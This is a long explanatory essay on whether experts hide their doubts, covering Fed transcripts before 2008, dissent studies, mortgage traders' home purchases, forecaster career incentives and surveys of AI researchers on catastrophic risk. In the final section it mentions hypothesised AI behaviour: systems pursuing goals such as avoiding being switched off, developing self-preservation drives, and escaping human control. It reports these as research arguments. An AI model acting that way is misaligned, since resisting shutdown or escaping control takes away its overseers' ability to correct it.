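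The Fed's bank supervisors, who knew most about the lenders, were usually absent from its policy meetings. Between 1996 and 2007, senior supervisors attended the meeting on LTCM, the one on housing and the last two of 2007. Members mentioned the supervision division eight times in those twelve years. In March 2008, Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed said it was "great to see some bank supervision people at this table" and suggested inviting them to more meetings. Besley and Hennessy told the Queen that nobody was responsible for assessing the risks as a whole, and this was true even within the Fed.

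I find the point about supervisors more convincing than the one about coffee, which rests on a single anecdote. The effect of the meeting format is hard to establish because we can't observe what livelier meetings in 2005 would have changed. The LTCM discussion suggests that the same committee could speak frankly when it had an emergency to discuss.

*Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, a working paper by three sociologists, reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It combines close reading of the transcripts from 2000 to 2008 with topic modelling. This technique uses software to find groups of words that tend to occur together, such as "mortgage" and "foreclosure", and measures how much of each discussion belongs to each group. Macroeconomic categories dominated the discussions throughout. Members discussed housing, subprime loans and mortgage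 securities separately and never combined them into a single account.

*Seeing Like the Fed* (Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz, 2017), the final version of the paper, attributes the failure to "positive asymmetry", a tendency to interpret uncomfortable facts in a favourable light, and to the content of macroeconomic theory. A macroeconomist asks how a fall in house prices will affect consumer spending, growth and inflation. To see the crisis coming, the committee needed to trace how missed mortgage payments reduce the value of a security, and how a bank that had borrowed overnight against that security can then no longer find a lender. Each step was familiar to somebody at the Fed, but the usual macroeconomic questions did not connect them.

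Golub and colleagues found that members rarely cited theory. That need not contradict this explanation, because people can take their questions from a theory without naming it, and the Greenbook supplied those questions at every meeting. A bigger difficulty is that almost any oversight can be blamed on a way of thinking. It would help to know whether people with a different background noticed more. Bies, who had managed risk at a bank before joining the Fed, asked the best questions, but she is only one case.

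The strongest evidence in the working paper is that even after Lehman Brothers collapsed, officials showed surprisingly little recognition that a serious economic meltdown was under way. The committee met the day after the bankruptcy and left interest rates unchanged. By then, an official who had privately expected a disaster would have had strong reason to say so. Along with the optimism of June 2005, this makes it much more likely that most members sincerely failed to see the danger than that they concealed it.

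### Dissent that members did hold back

However, Fed officials did hide disagreement about interest rates. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, compared what members said about rates under Greenspan with how they voted. Members formally dissented 7.5 percent of the time but disagreed in discussion about 30 percent of the time. With twelve voters, that is about one dissenting vote and three or four spoken disagreements per meeting. The committee nearly always adopted Greenspan's proposals unchanged.

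Some of this was ordinary bargaining. Besides the rate, the committee voted on a "bias", a statement of which way rates were more likely to move next. A member who wanted a rise might accept no change now if the statement leaned towards a rise later, and Meade found that the bias was important for reaching a consensus. In December 2006 Donald Kohn, who had answered Rajan at Jackson Hole, reported that some members worried that their individual public statements would make it harder to agree and to control the committee's message. This gave them a reason to keep quiet in public that had little to do with looking incompetent.

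In 1993, members learned that the Fed had kept transcripts of their meetings and would publish them. This comes closer to a test of whether concern for reputation affects what members say. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

In *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2004) modelled committee members who care how outsiders judge them, then tested the model on this change. The setting resembles the example of Ann and Ben, because Greenspan proposed a rate first and the others then responded. Meade and Stasavage recorded whether each participant voiced disagreement with his proposal between 1989 and 1997, as they describe in a later summary for VoxEU. Participants voiced disagreement less often after 1993, even allowing for economic conditions and the Fed's own inflation forecasts.

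Their best check uses the votes, which the Fed published both before and after 1993. Dissenting votes did not become rarer, as they should have if members had simply begun to agree with Greenspan too. Members also became less likely to object in the discussion and then vote in favour. This is better evidence of self-censorship than most of the testimony from the IMF, because it compares officials' behaviour before and after the audience changed and doesn't depend on memory.

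Hansen and colleagues, whose study of the same change appeared in the theory section, thought that comparing meetings before and after it could still mislead. The economy changed between the early and late 1990s, so members may have had less to argue about in the later meetings. They therefore compared newer members with experienced ones at the same meetings, where both groups faced the same economy.

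The researchers concluded that the gain from newcomers' better preparation was at least as large as the loss from their conformity. They based this on a measure of influence similar to the one Google first used to rank web pages. A member scores highly if colleagues later take up the topics that the member raised, and more highly if those colleagues are influential themselves. After 1993 the newcomers' influence rose, particularly over Greenspan, and the researchers inferred that the newcomers' remarks contained more information than before.

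They also found that meetings in general became more scripted and less interactive after 1993. This bears on Golub and colleagues' explanation of the Fed's failure. If Bies's questions went unanswered because members kept to prepared statements, and members prepared statements partly because the public would one day read them, then concern for reputation may have contributed to the failure indirectly. This could have happened without anyone hiding a fear of a crash, if members stuck to their scripts and did not pursue one another's half-formed worries.

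More recently, *Agree to Disagree* (Tsang and Yang, 2024) looked for disagreement that never became a dissenting vote. It used a language model to turn the sentences that voting members spoke between 1976 and 2018 into numbers, then trained a second model to predict whether a member would vote no from how their words differed from the chair's. The second model was trained on 3,950 cases, each covering one member at one meeting, and it gives each case a score from 0 for strong support to 1 for substantial opposition. Only 6.93 percent of the votes were dissents, but many members who voted yes had reservations. In May 1998, for example, Minehan told Greenspan she had wanted higher rates, partly because of "frothiness in financial markets", and then voted to leave them unchanged.

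Hidden dissent rises when inflation goes up or unemployment goes down, and members are more united in a downturn. Hidden dissent is also correlated with differences in members' published forecasts. Of the personal characteristics that Tsang and Yang examined, only education had a consistent effect. Most hidden dissent therefore seems to be ordinary disagreement about the economy that members did not think worth a dissenting vote. The method learns to recognize opposition from the language of members who voted against interest rate decisions, so it cannot detect a fear about banks that nobody voiced.

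### How private the room was

The transcripts from the years before the crisis all date from after 1993, so the speakers knew that the public would read their words. An official who feared a crash but wasn't sure of one could have expected to look foolish in five years if none came. With the figures in the Ann and Ben example, Ben would have to be about 87 percent sure of a crisis for contradicting Ann to be better for his reputation. Officials were also speaking in front of their colleagues, and Shiller had found it hard to mention bubbles even to a closed panel at the New York Fed.

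I would not discount the transcripts heavily for this, though that is a matter of judgement. Meyer was willing to look foolish on the record in 1998, when he complained that reporters knew more about LTCM than he did. In 2005 Guynn and Bies were willing to sound worried, and the Fed's own failings came up. Publication seems to have made members less likely to challenge the chairman's proposal for interest rates, where he had a definite position and expected a reply. A question about mortgage securities would not have challenged anyone's proposal, and members could have raised the subject without predicting anything, by asking the supervisors for a report on which banks held the securities.

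The transcripts are therefore good evidence that the committee as a whole did not expect a banking collapse, but weaker evidence of what any one member thought. A Reserve Bank president who had a doubt, saw that the staff were calm and said nothing would leave the same record as one who had no doubt.

### Dissent since the crisis

The Fed's next large mistake was to wait until March 2022 to raise interest rates, although prices had risen quickly in 2021. Lacker (2024), in *Changing Governance Practices Seem to Have Reduced the Diversity of Views*, argues that too few people inside the Fed had objected. Jeffrey Lacker became president of the Richmond Fed in 2004, and in the June 2005 discussion he was among those who thought that fundamentals might explain house prices. He quotes a 2023 paper in which Gauti Eggertsson and Kohn said that nobody on the committee had dissented between September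 2020 and June 2022. Lacker points out that James Bullard of the St. Louis Fed did dissent in March 2022, in favor of a larger rise, but by then the committee had already begun to act.

Lacker counted 0.73 dissents per meeting under Bernanke, 0.70 under Janet Yellen and 0.31 under Jerome Powell. Governors dissented 63 times in the 1980s but only twice between 1995 and the time he wrote. Before 2008 most economists outside the Fed also missed the danger, so agreement inside it was unsurprising. In 2021 outside economists disagreed widely about inflation, which makes the committee's near-unanimity harder to explain as a sincere shared mistake.

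Lacker offers two explanations, which he calls conjectures. The first is that the Fed's board in Washington, which had become more involved in choosing the presidents of the regional banks, may have steered the choice towards people who shared its views. In 2009 just over half of the presidents had published several academic papers on macroeconomics or monetary policy, but nobody with that background had become a president since 2011. The second is that members came to feel they should support the committee's position in public. The two explanations call for different remedies, because selection would produce members who sincerely agree, while pressure to show support would produce members who keep quiet. Lacker could not use transcripts to tell them apart, because those for 2021 were still secret.

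Dissent has since returned. In October 2025 one member wanted a larger cut in interest rates and another wanted none. *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (Gioino, 2026) reports four dissents in April 2026. Kevin Warsh, who succeeded Powell soon afterwards, had said he wanted a "good family fight". At his second meeting, in July, three members voted for higher rates. *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970* (Burns, 2026) reports that no new chairman since the 1970s had faced so much opposition so early. Powell had gone ten meetings before anyone dissented.

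On 28 October 2026 the committee voted 10–2 to leave rates unchanged. Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, and Lisa Cook, a governor whom President Trump has tried to fire, wanted to raise them. Gioino notes that a governor and a regional president had last dissented on the same side in October 1992, a year before members learned that the Fed would publish their discussions.

Members may have become more willing to vote against decisions they doubt, or they may disagree more. Inflation was 3.7 percent in September 2026, and Tsang and Yang found that reservations grow when inflation rises, whether or not members express them in votes. If a larger share of the members with doubts now vote no, that would suggest they have become more willing to dissent. The transcripts for 2026 will not appear until after 2030, but Tsang and Yang have also applied their model to the minutes, which the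 Fed publishes three weeks after each meeting, so a rough answer could come sooner.

More dissenting votes would not necessarily have helped in 2006. Bernanke faced his first dissent that August, from Lacker, who wanted a higher interest rate. The committee could evidently argue over a quarter of a percentage point while hardly discussing the banks. Changing what members discuss might matter more, and Warsh has announced such a change. According to Central Banking's *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings* (2026), some future meetings will be about strategy, with no policy decision. That would give someone like Bies more time to press a question about mortgage securities, provided the supervisors were there to answer it.

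## What insiders did with their own money, and what bold forecasts did to careers

People have less reason to perform for an audience when they invest their own savings than when they speak at a Federal Reserve meeting. Three economists therefore looked up the houses bought and sold by people who packaged and traded mortgages.

Insiders' statements from the time are hard to interpret. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano, of AIG's financial products business, told investors it was hard to imagine the insurer "losing $1" on its mortgage deals. Thirteen months later, the Federal Reserve had to rescue AIG. Cassano may have believed what he said, or he may have been calming shareholders. But lawsuits later uncovered emails in which traders called mortgage securities garbage. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2013), a working paper, also mentions a trader's 2005 song parody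 about churning out mortgage securities "even if the housing bubble looms".

### Looking up the traders' houses

For *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Cheng, Raina and Xiong started with the 1,760 people registered for the securitization industry's largest conference, which opened in Las Vegas in January 2006. They drew names at random, took extra names from firms at the centre of the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers and Countrywide, and dropped people who dealt in other loans, such as credit card debt. They went through 613 names to find 400 people whose property records they could identify. Most were vice presidents or managing directors, who priced and traded mortgage securities but did not run their firms.

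The researchers compared the mortgage managers with 400 stock analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders, and with 400 lawyers who did not practise property law. The analysts worked for similar firms and also had good years during the boom. The lawyers matched the managers in age and place of work. The researchers used deeds and tax records to find every home these people had owned between 2000 and 2010, 1,887 in all. The records also covered people who bought nothing, which matters because a cautious person would not buy.

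Suppose a manager earning $300,000 a year bought a $900,000 house with a 20 percent deposit. If prices fell by 30 percent, he would lose $270,000, which is his whole deposit plus another $90,000, and the same fall would threaten his job. Someone who privately expected it should have sold, or at least not bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one. Cheng and colleagues concentrated on those purchases because people often buy a first home at a certain stage of life, whatever they think of prices. They preferred houses to shares in the managers' own firms because employees may keep such shares out of loyalty.

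| Per 100 homeowners | Mortgage managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Bought a second or more expensive home, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The managers did not get out of the housing market early. They sold less often than the analysts in all three years, though none of the differences in sales is statistically significant. They were not cautious about buying either. In 2005, after adjusting for age and for how many people already owned several homes, they made 6.8 more of these purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts. That gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap of 3.7 with the lawyers could be.

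The managers had been just as keen in 2002, when the adjusted gap with the analysts was 6.5. They may simply have liked property or had more money to spend on it, so the 2005 figure is weak evidence that they were unusually optimistic at the peak. But the gap didn't narrow as prices rose, as it should have if the managers had become alarmed.

In 2004–05, managers in Southern California made about 22 more home purchases per 100 homeowners a year than local analysts did, compared with 5 or 6 more in New York. The Californian comparison involves only 52 people, so the exact figure means little. The Californian managers should have had more warning than those in New York, because house prices swung much more in Los Angeles, rising by more than 170 percent between 2000 and 2006 and then falling by more than 40 percent.

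Cheng and colleagues also compared the results of each person's trades with what would have happened if they had kept the homes they owned at the start of 2000 and never traded again. By the end of 2010, trading had lowered the managers' returns by 3.8 percentage points, against 2.0 for both the analysts and the lawyers. The adjusted gap between the managers and the analysts was 2.7 points. These figures assume that everyone paid cash, so people with mortgages probably lost more.

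The differences among the managers are more revealing. Those who worked for firms that issued and sold mortgage securities did 6 points worse than those who worked for investors. If the sellers had known they were unloading bad assets before a crash, they should have done better. Staff at the firms whose shares fell furthest in the crisis also did worse than staff at the firms that came through best.

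### Could they have known and bought anyway?

People also buy houses to live in and to show off. Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* reports that John Paulson, who made a fortune from the crash, paid nearly $15 million for a Manhattan townhouse in 2004 and $12.8 million for a house in Southampton in 2006. Steve Eisman, another investor who bet against housing, bought a Park Avenue apartment for nearly $7 million eight months before Lehman failed, and later sold it at a loss without living in it. Nouriel Roubini said in November 2010 that house prices could fall another 10 percent, and bought a $5.5 million penthouse the next month.

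These cases are a good reason not to infer a person's beliefs from one purchase. But Paulson had bet hundreds of millions of dollars on a crash, so he stood to gain from one even if his own houses lost value. A crash would hurt both the managers' salaries and the value of their homes. In theory, they could have protected themselves by betting against homebuilders' shares, which property records would not show. Cheng and colleagues think this was probably uncommon, because such bets are expensive and don't closely track the value of a particular house.

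A more serious problem is that the managers' incomes had risen faster than the analysts'. The managers who bought homes in 2004–06 had an average income of $339,000, 37 percent more than those who bought in 2000–03, while the analysts' average had risen 16 percent. Bigger bonuses could have masked some caution among the managers. A manager who knew that the bonuses would not last should have bought a cheaper home relative to his income, but the average price the managers paid rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.4 times income. The analysts' average rose by the same amount, from 2.9 to 3.1. The income figures come from mortgage applications and cover only 73 of the managers in the boom years, so this check is rough.

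Cheng and colleagues found no sign that the managers were passing the risk to their lenders either. Their typical loan stayed close to 80 percent of the price, much like everyone else's, and they did not favour states where borrowers can more easily walk away from a mortgage. Their second homes were more often apartments than the analysts' were, and no further from their main homes, which suggests that they bought some to rent out. They also sold many of their boom-time purchases in 2007 and 2008. Most of the extra selling seems to have come from people who had lost their jobs, so the managers had probably expected their good incomes to continue.

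The study is convincing evidence against "full awareness", its term for a belief that a crash was likely and imminent. It is much weaker evidence against milder doubts. A manager might have seen a 25 percent chance that prices would fall by 30 percent and a 75 percent chance that they would rise by 10 percent. On average she would have expected no change, and she might still have bought a house she wanted to live in. Yet if many managers had reported that estimate in 2005, it would have been an extraordinary warning. As the example of Ann and Ben showed, doubts of this size are enough for reputational herding, so the house purchases cannot rule it out.

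The managers could also have known that particular loans were bad without expecting house prices to fall everywhere. *What the Bankers Knew*, a Tuck School of Business article on the research, reports that Cheng makes this distinction. In a VoxEU summary, Cheng, Raina and Xiong add that if Wall Street helped loosen lending standards, it apparently did so without expecting a wider crash. This would reconcile the scornful emails with the second homes, since a trader could have thought a security was garbage and still expected his own house to keep its value.

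None of the 400 was in the sample as an economist, and people who sell mortgages for a living have reasons to be hopeful about housing that a professor or an IMF official does not share. Still, the 400 had direct knowledge of the loans, while an economist who privately expected a crash would have had to work it out from poorer information. If the people with the best information about the mortgage market were buying second homes, that makes it less likely that many economists knew a crash was coming.

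### What a bold forecast costs a young analyst

Even if the managers were sincere, fear for one's career does affect people whose job is to forecast. Stock analysts are convenient to study because many of them predict the profits of the same companies. Researchers can compare each prediction with the consensus and the actual result, then see what happened to the analyst's career.

Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. Inexperienced analysts were also more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus, even when accuracy was the same. These penalties help explain why inexperienced analysts stay closer to the consensus.

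Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, also found that analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had more experience, a better record or a larger employer. Neither result proves that fear makes less experienced analysts cautious, because experienced analysts may also have better private information and so more reason to disagree with the consensus.

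Employers also care whether an analyst is more or less optimistic than the consensus. Hong and Kubik later found, in *Analyzing the Analysts*, that among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to make good career moves, such as a move to a more prestigious firm. Accuracy mattered less and optimism more when analysts covered companies whose shares their own employer was helping to sell. The same shift happened across the industry during the stock market mania of the late 1990s. Analysts therefore had less to gain from being right about bad news during the mania, when investors most needed to hear it.

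This is a real career penalty, but not quite reputational herding, because a brokerage that rewards optimism to sell shares is not judging the analyst's competence. An analyst who responds by leaving out bad news is censoring herself for commercial reasons.

Some evidence also contradicts the idea that analysts generally herd. Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found that on average analysts gave their private information too much weight, which pushes forecasts away from the consensus. But analysts seem more willing to depart from the consensus when they are optimistic. They overweighted their private information more when their forecast was above the consensus than when it was below, and sometimes gave it too little weight when their forecast was unfavourable.

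### Whether economists grow bolder with age

Economists who forecast the whole economy face a different job market, and the evidence on them is mixed. Lamont (2002) found in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* that established forecasters are bolder and less accurate, using *Business Week*'s year-end predictions from 1971 to 1992 by 118 economists and 15 statistical models. An economist's growth forecast moved another 0.22 percentage points away from the consensus with every ten extra years of experience, according to *The Numbers Game* (The University of Chicago Magazine, 1996).

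This increase in boldness does not seem to come from security making people more candid. Forecasters who stayed with one employer hardly changed over their careers, and the increase was concentrated among 11 people who founded consulting firms named after themselves. Lamont's explanation was that owners want publicity and that a lucky bold forecast helps a reputation more than a bad one hurts it, so their career incentive worked against herding.

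Attempts to repeat the result with other data have mostly failed. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, used the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel, which also names its economists, from 1982 to 2002. They found that forecasters moved slightly closer to the average over time. Someone with ten years on the panel would be about 0.04 percentage points nearer the average interest rate forecast than a newcomer. Part of this effect may come from economists who made extreme and wrong forecasts and then dropped out to avoid embarrassment.

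*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997), which uses the Philadelphia Fed's anonymous survey, also contradicts Lamont. It suggests that a difference in how the two surveys work could explain both results. Anonymity is an obvious candidate, because nobody gets publicity from a forecast without a name on it. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the *Wall Street Journal* prints names too.

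Mitchell and Pearce confirmed that owners seek attention. Forecasters whose firms bore their names made interest rate forecasts that were 0.13 to 0.22 percentage points further from the average than those of other forecasters, while economists at commercial banks stayed closer to it. The bold forecasters showed little skill. Of the 33 economists who had made at least twenty forecasts, none predicted the long-term interest rate as accurately as someone assuming it would not change.

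Where an economist worked therefore seems to matter more than age. In 2006 an economist who ran a consultancy could gain from an alarming forecast, while one at a large bank had more reason to stay near the consensus. As one would expect, some of the loudest warnings came from people outside the big institutions.

The measured effects are also small compared with the forecasting error. January 2008 forecasts of growth in 2009 were off by about six percentage points, while on Lamont's figures thirty years of experience would move a forecast by about 0.7 points, up or down. However, comparing older forecasters with younger ones would miss any pressure that affected everybody equally, and none of these studies measures what happens to an economist who says the banks may fail.

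### How career pressure could produce sincere belief

The two kinds of evidence are compatible if career pressure affected what people came to believe, or what they bothered to find out, more than what they were willing to say.

Turnover can reduce the share of worried analysts at a firm even if nobody hides or changes an opinion. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20 of a firm's 100 analysts are worried about housing, and that each year a fifth of the worried analysts and a tenth of the others leave or lose their jobs. After five years, only 12 percent of the original analysts still at the firm will be worried. The firm could speed this up by hiring optimists, who Cheng and colleagues suggest are cheaper to motivate. The bank risk manager described the same process when telling Rajan that people who talked about risk were no longer there.

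Career pressure can also discourage people from looking, as it did in Ben's extended example. Hong and colleagues found that inexperienced analysts were less likely to issue timely forecasts and revised their forecasts more often. They may have been waiting to see what others predicted instead of doing their own research.

People may also talk themselves into the convenient view. The poor results of the managers who sold mortgage securities fit Bénabou's account of groupthink. A manager whose job and bonus depended on housing would have found it hard to keep working while believing that the housing market was about to collapse.

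This explanation is plausible, but it combines evidence about stock analysts with evidence about mortgage managers, and nobody in either group links the two. The managers may have made an ordinary mistake. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot show why the managers were unaware of the bubble, and that even a careful reading of all the available information might not have revealed it.

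Following individuals over time would help distinguish these possibilities. If working on a mortgage desk changed people's beliefs, new recruits should have become more eager to buy property the longer they stayed. If firms chose optimists, recruits should have been eager to buy before they arrived. The property records go back far enough to check this, and many managers have posted their job histories online.

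## Whether AI experts are holding back what they think

Few economists warned of a banking collapse in 2006, but by late 2026 many AI experts, including people who build the technology, were warning of disaster. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the automation of AI research. They saw "a real risk" that AI's abilities would grow faster than anyone could understand or control, and asked the US government to support work on ways to slow it down. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

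The warnings in September were blunter. Anthropic's head of alignment science, whose field is getting AI systems to do what people intend, wrote that "AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes the post to criticise it. Paul Christiano, who helped develop a standard method of training chatbots, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that an employee leaving Anthropic accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

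Several chief executives then called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. By then, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to a poll described in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

None of these people kept quiet. If experts are still holding something back, they must be either some of the many researchers who never comment in public or company employees who are leaving out part of what they know.

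### Before warnings were common

The idea that AI experts kept quiet about their worries is more plausible for the 2010s. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. According to the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, people often assumed or stated that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction. But when the group surveyed AI researchers in 2016, the median answer was a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

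In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When AI Impacts repeated its survey that year, the median answer was still 5 percent. Public statements had therefore changed far more than anonymous answers, as one would expect if fear of ridicule had kept some researchers quiet and then eased.

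Many researchers may have had no opinion to hold back because they had never considered the question until the release of ChatGPT led journalists to ask it. They may have given AI Impacts a number only because its survey form had a field for one. Others changed their minds. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, said in 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were at least thirty to fifty years away, and that he no longer thought so.

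### Anonymous answers

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. A researcher could favour this policy because of concerns about jobs or cyberattacks rather than catastrophe. Several slightly older surveys asked about catastrophe directly.

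The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers its LEAP expert panel gave in May and June 2026. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) describes a study of 272 experts in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants normally see a summary of the group's answers between rounds and may revise their own, so some of the experts' agreement may come from the method. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading AI conference, and got 111 replies.

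The two largest surveys are older. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers in summer 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They give a response rate of 7.6 percent, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4 percent, which matches the number of responses analysed. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers and heard from 2,778, or 15 percent. It paid respondents, and its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about extinction would not be the only ones to reply.

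| Survey | Question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10 percent of people within five years | Median 2 percent if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10 percent if it is rapid |
| Noetel, late 2025 | Chance of catastrophe within five years from each of 24 risks | Above 10 percent for 18 of them |
| Field, 2025 | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77 percent agree |
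| Field, 2025 | Are catastrophic risks generally overstated? | 43 percent agree |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3 percent name existential risk |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5 percent |

These results look contradictory mainly because the questions differ. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that the Delphi experts counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is far less severe than extinction. And a researcher who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction might still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening.

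Even so, O'Donovan and colleagues' survey is evidence against widespread hidden alarm. Respondents answered in their own words and most often wrote about malicious use (11 percent) or misuse (10 percent). Another 4 percent named alignment and control, which overlaps with existential risk. In the same survey, 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks or were about equal to them. These answers are more than two years old, however, and some respondents will have changed their minds.

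LEAP's experts were willing to predict harm. Their median forecast was a 62 percent chance that AI would cause a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 35 percent among members of the public. If fear of sounding alarmist had been holding them back, this forecast should have been low too. They appear to think a serious accident is more likely than not but don't expect a global catastrophe.

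Respondents also disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that on one version of AI Impacts' extinction question, which 1,321 people answered, the median was 5 percent but the mean was 16.2 percent, because a minority gave much higher numbers.

A survey can also be unrepresentative because people choose whether to take part. When the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk answered a similar question beforehand, their mean answer was 50.5 percent. Sceptics may be less likely to respond. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take AI Impacts' survey in 2023 after reading the questions because he thought many were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

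AI Impacts' best answer to this criticism is that the median was also 5 percent among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of machines smarter than people, and who were probably not campaigners. But this also weakens the idea that the survey uncovered a secret fear. Someone who can't remember thinking about a subject has not been hiding an opinion on it, and the 5 percent may mean little more than that these respondents thought the outcome unlikely but weren't sure.

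### Researchers who have not looked

Field's survey gives more direct evidence of inattention. He asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. This is one of the main arguments for expecting trouble from AI, but 63 percent of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. A third said the same of the alignment problem. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas.

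Field concludes that better explanations of the danger might make more researchers concerned. But some researchers could be unfamiliar with the danger because they already find it far-fetched and see little reason to read about it. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

Field found two clusters of opinion. One group sees AI as a tool that people can always turn off, and the other expects advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. Each group's beliefs are consistent with one another, as one would expect if the disagreement were sincere. Respondents who hid their fears from colleagues would have had little reason to keep hiding them across nine statements in an anonymous questionnaire. Opinions were also milder than the public argument suggests. At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that researchers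 should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people generally overstate those risks.

### Comparing named experts with anonymous ones

Well-known AI experts sound more alarmed in public than anonymous ones do, whereas reputational herding predicts that experts will sound calmer in public than in private. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists eleven people's public estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, often called "p(doom)". The lowest is under 0.01 percent, from the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, and the highest is 99.9 percent, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. If each range is replaced by its midpoint, the median is 20 percent, four times the median in AI Impacts' survey.

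The comparison is lopsided because people who publish an estimate of the risk usually care about the subject. According to Field, about 40 percent of AI Impacts' respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent, and most of them have presumably never said so in public. Some may be nervous about doing so, but researchers do not normally publish their opinion on everything, and most have never had a journalist ask about this.

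Comparing what the same person says in different settings would be more informative. Hinton's public estimate of the risk is 10 to 20 percent, but he said in 2024 that he would put it above 50 percent based on his own impression of the evidence. He had lowered the number because other experts he respects are less worried. This resembles an information cascade more than reputational herding, since he was giving weight to other people's judgement and said so openly.

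Hinton's adjustment is reasonable, but it can mislead anyone who averages experts' opinions. Suppose Hinton's own evidence points to 50 percent and a colleague's points to 2 percent, and Hinton announces 15 percent after hearing the colleague. Averaging the two original opinions gives 26 percent, but a listener who averages 15 and 2 gets 8.5 percent because the colleague's optimism is counted twice. If many experts defer to one another like this, their public estimates will be closer together than the estimates they would reach from their own evidence, although nobody has concealed anything.

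Pressure could also work in the opposite direction, so that an employee who thinks the danger is exaggerated keeps quiet at a company whose leaders talk about catastrophe. Shendruk objects that p(doom) figures sound scientific but have no data behind them, and that they distract people from what is really happening. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Hinton himself told CNN anybody who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 5 percent of respondents named hype as their biggest worry, more than named existential risk.

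Sceptics also show little sign of being afraid to speak. LeCun, who runs his own AI company, says that an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear one. The public argument between people like him and people like Hinton appears to be a sincere disagreement.

### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Pluralistic ignorance is easier to test, because a survey can ask people to guess what their colleagues think. Julian Michael and colleagues did this for natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's chatbots, in the 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey. The 480 respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements and then estimated how many others in the field would agree.

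Researchers badly misjudged one another's views on some subjects. Only 17 percent thought that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but on average they guessed that 47 percent did. Many sceptics must have wrongly believed that about half their colleagues were enthusiasts. Researchers can misjudge opinion in their own field by thirty percentage points, even when they meet at conferences and read one another's papers.

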